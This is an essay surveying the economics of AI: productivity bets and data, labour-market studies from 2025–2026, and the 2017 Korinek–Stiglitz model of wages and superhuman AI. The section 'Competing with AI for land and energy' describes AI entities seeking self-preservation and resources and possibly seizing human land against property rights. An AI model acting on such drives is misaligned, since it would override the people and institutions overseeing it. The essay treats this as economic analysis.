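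In 2020, Gordon and Brynjolfsson made a public bet on productivity growth. Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8 percent a year in US private nonfarm businesses from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to the terms quoted in McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that the stake is $400 and quotes Gordon as still saying of AI, "It's not going to be a revolution."

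By 2026, Gordon had changed his mind. The staffing company Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation* quotes him as saying he is "clearly going to lose" the bet, and reports that he expects AI to transform or eliminate about a third of US white-collar jobs within five years. Productivity growth has averaged about 2.2 percent since late 2019, so he can win only if it averages less than about 1 percent for the rest of the decade. But the bet is only about how fast productivity grows, so a win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI was the cause.

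Acemoglu, co-author of the robot study, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks he expected firms to find profitable to automate in that time, roughly 5 percent, by the expected cost saving on each, roughly 14 percent. Goldman Sachs forecast a 15 percent rise in productivity over ten years once firms had widely adopted generative AI, according to Marketplace. Either forecast is compatible with large gains in single jobs. Customer service agents in one of Brynjolfsson's studies became as much as 34 percent more productive with AI, but they are a small part of the workforce.

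Acemoglu's low estimate depends on what AI could do in 2024 and how quickly he expected firms to adopt it. In June 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubted that current models were close. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If it can, and firms adopt it quickly, the 2024 estimate will be far too low.

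### Testing for lags

Slow growth cannot refute the idea that lags explain it unless supporters of that idea commit to a maximum delay. If AI takes as long as electricity did, productivity growth could stay slow until the 2040s without contradicting them. Fast growth is not conclusive either. Daniel Rock told McAfee that current statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. In that case, the J-curve for machine learning is rising while the one for generative AI may be falling, and almost any national figure could fit the theory.

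Individual firms offer a better test of whether lags explain the slow growth. The delay found for computers was seven years. If firms that adopted AI early and paid for the reorganisation still did no better than similar firms after seven years, this would be strong evidence against the lag explanation.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on US manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell after firms introduced AI, but early adopters later grew faster on average. The losses were at least partly real, since unfinished goods piled up and firms bought robots and cut staff. In the toy firm, by contrast, the true value of production never falls.

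The result supports the J-curve, but only firms that got through the early losses saw the later gains, so those gains overstate what a firm could expect when it adopted AI. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study, and its data end before the release of ChatGPT. These firms could not have had much effect on national productivity by then either. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, based on a survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants.

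### US productivity in 2026

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1 percent over twelve months, which is a better guide because quarterly figures are noisy. The same release revised the second-quarter rate up from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

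Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so growth has returned to normal but is not yet a boom. In manufacturing, where the firm-level evidence comes from, productivity has grown by only about 0.5 percent a year over the same period.

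In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI take-off was finally visible. He pointed to GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs, as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. By September, the figures for that quarter were much weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in business output, which covers about three quarters of GDP, at 1.5 percent and productivity growth at 1.6 percent. Lower estimates of hours worked helped his case by raising measured productivity in 2024 and 2025.

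AI probably accounts for some of the rise since 2019, but the national data cannot show how much. The faster average includes almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Spending on data centres can also raise output per hour by adding capital, and RAND, a US research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in investment can give a misleading picture of long-term growth. For AI to explain the whole increase of 0.7 percentage points a year, its effect would have to be about ten times the annual gain that Acemoglu estimated. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told clients in February that AI was still missing from the national data (Fortune, 2026). In August, Syverson (2026) still considered it an open question whether AI would speed up productivity growth as earlier general purpose technologies had.

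## December 2017: income distribution, unemployment and superhuman AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argued that the main economic challenge of AI is how to distribute its gains, since faster productivity growth would not by itself make workers better off. They thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to assist them, so their models concern worker-replacing progress, meaning technology that substitutes perfectly for human labour.

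### Compensation as missing insurance

If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would become workers or innovators, most would want protection against being replaced by machines. They would therefore agree in advance that the winners from any invention would compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating workers does not interfere with an efficient market, because it replaces insurance that an ideal market would have sold.

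In practice, nobody could have bought insurance against AI lowering their wages. People cannot write a contract about an invention they have not imagined, and once they recognise the threat, the premium is already high. Innovators, the natural insurers, would know more about the risk than their customers and would have little reason to innovate if they had to hand over all their gains.

Taxes can also weaken the incentive to innovate. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that a 50 percent tax on Bill Gates's returns above $10 billion would hardly have discouraged him. Their argument is plausible for a few enormous fortunes, but less so for the broad taxes a government might need to compensate most of the workforce.

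The insurance argument also gives innovators who already know they have won no reason to share their gains. For them, the paper makes a political argument. Workers who lose from a technology and are not compensated have good reason to oppose it, and in a democracy they may be the majority.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If markets work well and transfers cost nothing, any invention that raises total output can become one, because the winners gain more than the losers lose and can compensate them. But taxes may discourage investment, and rich people may avoid them. If too much of the gain is lost this way, no transfer can fully compensate the workers who lose out.

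When markets fail, an invention can leave everyone poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of US farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down food prices and farm incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they bought fewer factory goods, so city workers suffered as well. This explanation comes from a model that Stiglitz helped build, and other accounts of the Depression give farming a much smaller role. Korinek and Stiglitz do not assume that AI will have the same effect.

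### Wages when machines supply labour

The core model is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where Y is output, K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are simply added together, an hour of one is worth exactly as much as an hour of the other. Doubling both capital and total labour doubles output.

In this example, Y = √(K × L), where L = H + M, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machine labour. The table shows the effect of adding machine labour.

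| Case | Output | Human wages | Machine earnings | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labour | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| M = 21, K = 100 | 110 | 45.5 | 9.5 | 55 |
| M = 21, K = 121 | 121 | 50 | 10.5 | 60.5 |
| M = 300, K = 100 | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

With 21 units of machine labour, output rises by 10 percent but human wages fall by 9 percent. Labour has become more plentiful and capital relatively scarcer, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. For one small addition of machine labour, the transfer is exactly zero-sum:

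(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

F_LL is the change in the wage when labour rises by one unit, and F_KL is the change in the return on each unit of capital. The first term is therefore the loss to existing labour, and the second is the gain to capital. At the starting point, they are −0.25 and +0.25. The new machine labour earns 0.5, which equals what it adds to output.

Workers' losses do not exactly match capital owners' gains when the addition of machines is large. When M rises to 21, workers lose 4.55 and capital owners gain 5. The other 0.45 comes from the owners of the first machines, whose earnings fall as more machines are added.

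A tax of 4.55 on capital owners would restore workers' income to 50 and still leave the owners with 50.45. The tax would not discourage investment already made, but the government would have to tell old capital from new, which Korinek and Stiglitz admit is hard in practice. If administration and avoidance used up more than 9 percent of the revenue, the capital owners' windfall would no longer cover the workers' loss, and the government would have to tax the machines' earnings as well.

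In the long run, a higher return on capital leads people to build more of it. Once capital also reaches 121, human wages return to 50, although their share of income has fallen from 50 to 41 percent. If capital and machine labour keep growing together, that share approaches zero while wages stay at 50. Wages can dip before capital catches up, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that this may take decades.

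Wages fall permanently if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If K in the last row of the table is land, total labour has quadrupled, human wages have halved and landowners' income has doubled. The size of the fall in wages depends on land's share of all income, which is half in this example. If that share were a constant 5 percent, the same increase in labour would lower wages by only about 7 percent.

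Land is easier to tax than machines because a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. Taking half of the landowners' gain of 50 would fully compensate the workers. But workers also need somewhere to live, so higher land prices could hurt them even if factories needed no land.

If a government cannot make direct transfers, it can use patents and capital taxes as "second-best" tools. Shorter patents bring consumers the price cuts that follow a patent's expiry sooner, but slow innovation by giving inventors less reason to build worker-replacing machines. A government can instead allow long patents and pay workers from a tax on capital. In the example, a tax of about 8 percent of capital income would raise the 4.55. This works only if the tax does not lead investors to hold much less capital, which would reduce wages again.

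### Two routes to unemployment

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the income from progress usually pays for new jobs, but they give two reasons why unemployment could rise anyway.

One cause of unemployment is that wages may not fall far enough. Employers often pay more than the market requires because workers who feel cheated put in less effort. In the example, everyone keeps a job only if pay falls from 0.50 to about 0.45 per worker. If employers hold it at 0.50, they want only 100 units of labour. Machines supply 21 of those, so 21 people lose their jobs and output stays at 100. In an extreme case, a person's work could be worth less than the cost of staying alive, so no employer could pay a wage that keeps the worker healthy enough to be useful.

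The other reason is that machines may destroy jobs faster than workers can find new ones, especially if workers need different skills. This unemployment is temporary in principle but can last for years. Governments can help with retraining and moving costs. Korinek and Stiglitz add that job subsidies may be better than unconditional payments if people also value the meaning that work gives them.

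### AI and jobs, 2025–2026

The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI can do. For the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records for millions of US workers through June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 16 percent in the November 2025 version. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

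The three economists do not present the 19 percent as a causal estimate. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used Danish data on firms' actual AI use to compare firms that first used it in 2023 with firms that did not. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier path than employment at the other firms. The entire gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. The effect was too small to show up in national employment, and AI adoption explained only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries.

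In both countries, firms mainly reduced hiring and left pay alone, which fits the theory that wages do not adjust. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent in the US occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment.

The evidence for slow transitions is also mixed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that US unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. This was because unemployed people took longer to find jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz had described faster progress as an increase in the rate at which workers lose their jobs, but Kaymak did not find such an increase.

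Other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Such broad averages could easily hide an effect confined to hiring in some occupations.

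Employers blamed AI for about 40 percent of layoffs in May 2026, up from 4.5 percent in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. These figures are weak evidence, because a company may rather blame AI than poor sales. The US unemployment rate was still 4.2 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). AI has probably reduced hiring in some exposed jobs, but its effect on total employment has so far been small.

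### Competing with AI for land and energy

The last part of the 2017 paper considers AI that is more intelligent than people. It draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Korinek and Stiglitz suppose that people cannot own such systems and that the systems earn and spend money for themselves. Rich people who used technology to enhance their intelligence could eventually become a separate class in the same way.

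Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit the size of the human population. Over the next two centuries, richer countries escaped this limit because production grew faster than population. AI entities could bring the limit back, because they would become ever more productive and cheaper to make, while raising a child would take about as much food and housing as before.

At first, people would benefit from cheap goods. Later, AI entities would bid up the price of land and energy until many people could not afford enough of either. The population could then shrink without anyone starving, because people decided they could not afford enough children to replace themselves.

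People would start with the advantage of already owning scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest banning people from selling some of these to AI entities, which would create a human "reservation." Without a ban, many owners would sell, because AI entities could outbid any human buyer and may be more patient than people. Energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a regular supply, or an income that rises with its price.

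The two economists concede in a footnote that this plan assumes AI entities will respect property rights. In another footnote, they explain why that assumption may not hold. People might be no more able to control superintelligent AI than a two-year-old would be to enforce property rights against adults. In that case, people could not defend their land against the AI either.

AI entities might uphold property law because they need it to trade with each other, but they could do so without extending it to people. The plan could stop people from selling their resources, but it could not stop AI from taking them, because a ban on sales protects the weaker side only while the stronger side keeps it in place. In 1887, for example, the US government began dividing Native American reservations into private plots and opening the rest to settlers, and by 1934, tribes had lost about two thirds of their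 land.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that anyone could halt AI. They argued that progress might have to stop well before general AI was possible, and that a graduate student working in a garage might still build it. In 2026, AI company employees and several chief executives called for the more modest aim of slowing the most advanced development. This is more practical than the garage example suggests, because the strongest models come from a few companies with huge data centres. It would become less practical if better algorithms let small groups build equally capable systems.

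In July 2026, Korinek helped organise a different appeal, which called for preparation instead of a slowdown. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stiglitz signed it, as did the economist Tyler Cowen, according to the Cato Institute.

### Cowen's objections

Cowen, the discussant of the 2017 paper, pointed out in *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people who lose pay to automation also gain from cheaper goods. The gain could be large for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but smaller if the best AI needs expensive hardware. Korinek and Stiglitz's model has only one product and measures wages in units of it, so those wages already account for cheaper production. Cowen's point matters when people buy many things. A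 worker whose pay falls may still be better off if they spend most of it on goods that automation makes cheaper, but probably not if half of it goes to rent.

If goods become very cheap, owning a little wealth could replace earning a wage. Cowen suggested giving everyone land, a grant at birth or shares in a national investment fund. But he doubted that democracy could survive if most national income passed through the government. In Brunei and Qatar, citizens live largely on oil and gas money while foreigners do much of the work, and the rulers can buy off potential opponents. Norway also has oil, but it would be rich without it. The 2017 paper shows that a government could afford to compensate workers but does not discuss the politics, which is a serious gap.

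Some losers may also live in countries that cannot tax the winners, and voters rarely support large transfers abroad. Poor countries have often industrialised by offering cheap labour, which matters less when factories need few workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse half a century of gains in developing countries.

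### Later work on wages and policy

In the 2017 model, machines replace workers regardless of government research policy. Korinek and Stiglitz later asked whether policy could steer innovation toward technology that helps workers. The 2020 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* gave intelligent assistants as an example of such technology. According to the 2026 version, steering is most valuable where social safety nets are inefficient. Its benefits grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but they eventually decline, and redistribution becomes more important. In March 2026, Stiglitz told Fortune that AI would help plumbers diagnose faults, but that people would still need the plumber.

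Korinek and Donghyun Suh replaced the single kind of labour with many tasks of different complexity. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, and may rise forever if automation is slow enough. The table above shows a simple version of this race, in which 21 units of machine labour lower wages only until capital catches up.

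In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a co-author of the robot study, is more optimistic about the level of wages than about labour's share of income. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

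Total wages nevertheless do not fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could form a separate economy without AI and produce what they had produced before. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the separate economy would have to compete for them. Even then, the combined income from labour and scarce resources does not fall. In the last row of the table, human wages drop from 50 to 25, but wages and land income together rise from 100 to 125. Workers lose income unless they own enough land for its higher income to offset the fall in their wages.

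Restrepo presented this work as part of a new NBER project. Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson organised the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* at Stanford in September 2025. According to their introduction to the conference volume, they asked participants to assume that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow. The 2017 conference dealt mostly with AI that did specific tasks.

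In the new volume, Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask how governments could raise money once wages are a small part of income. They propose first shifting taxes from labour to consumption, and later taxing autonomous AI systems directly. In their model, the best rate for the later tax depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is. As with the human reservation, this tax can work only if governments can still enforce it.
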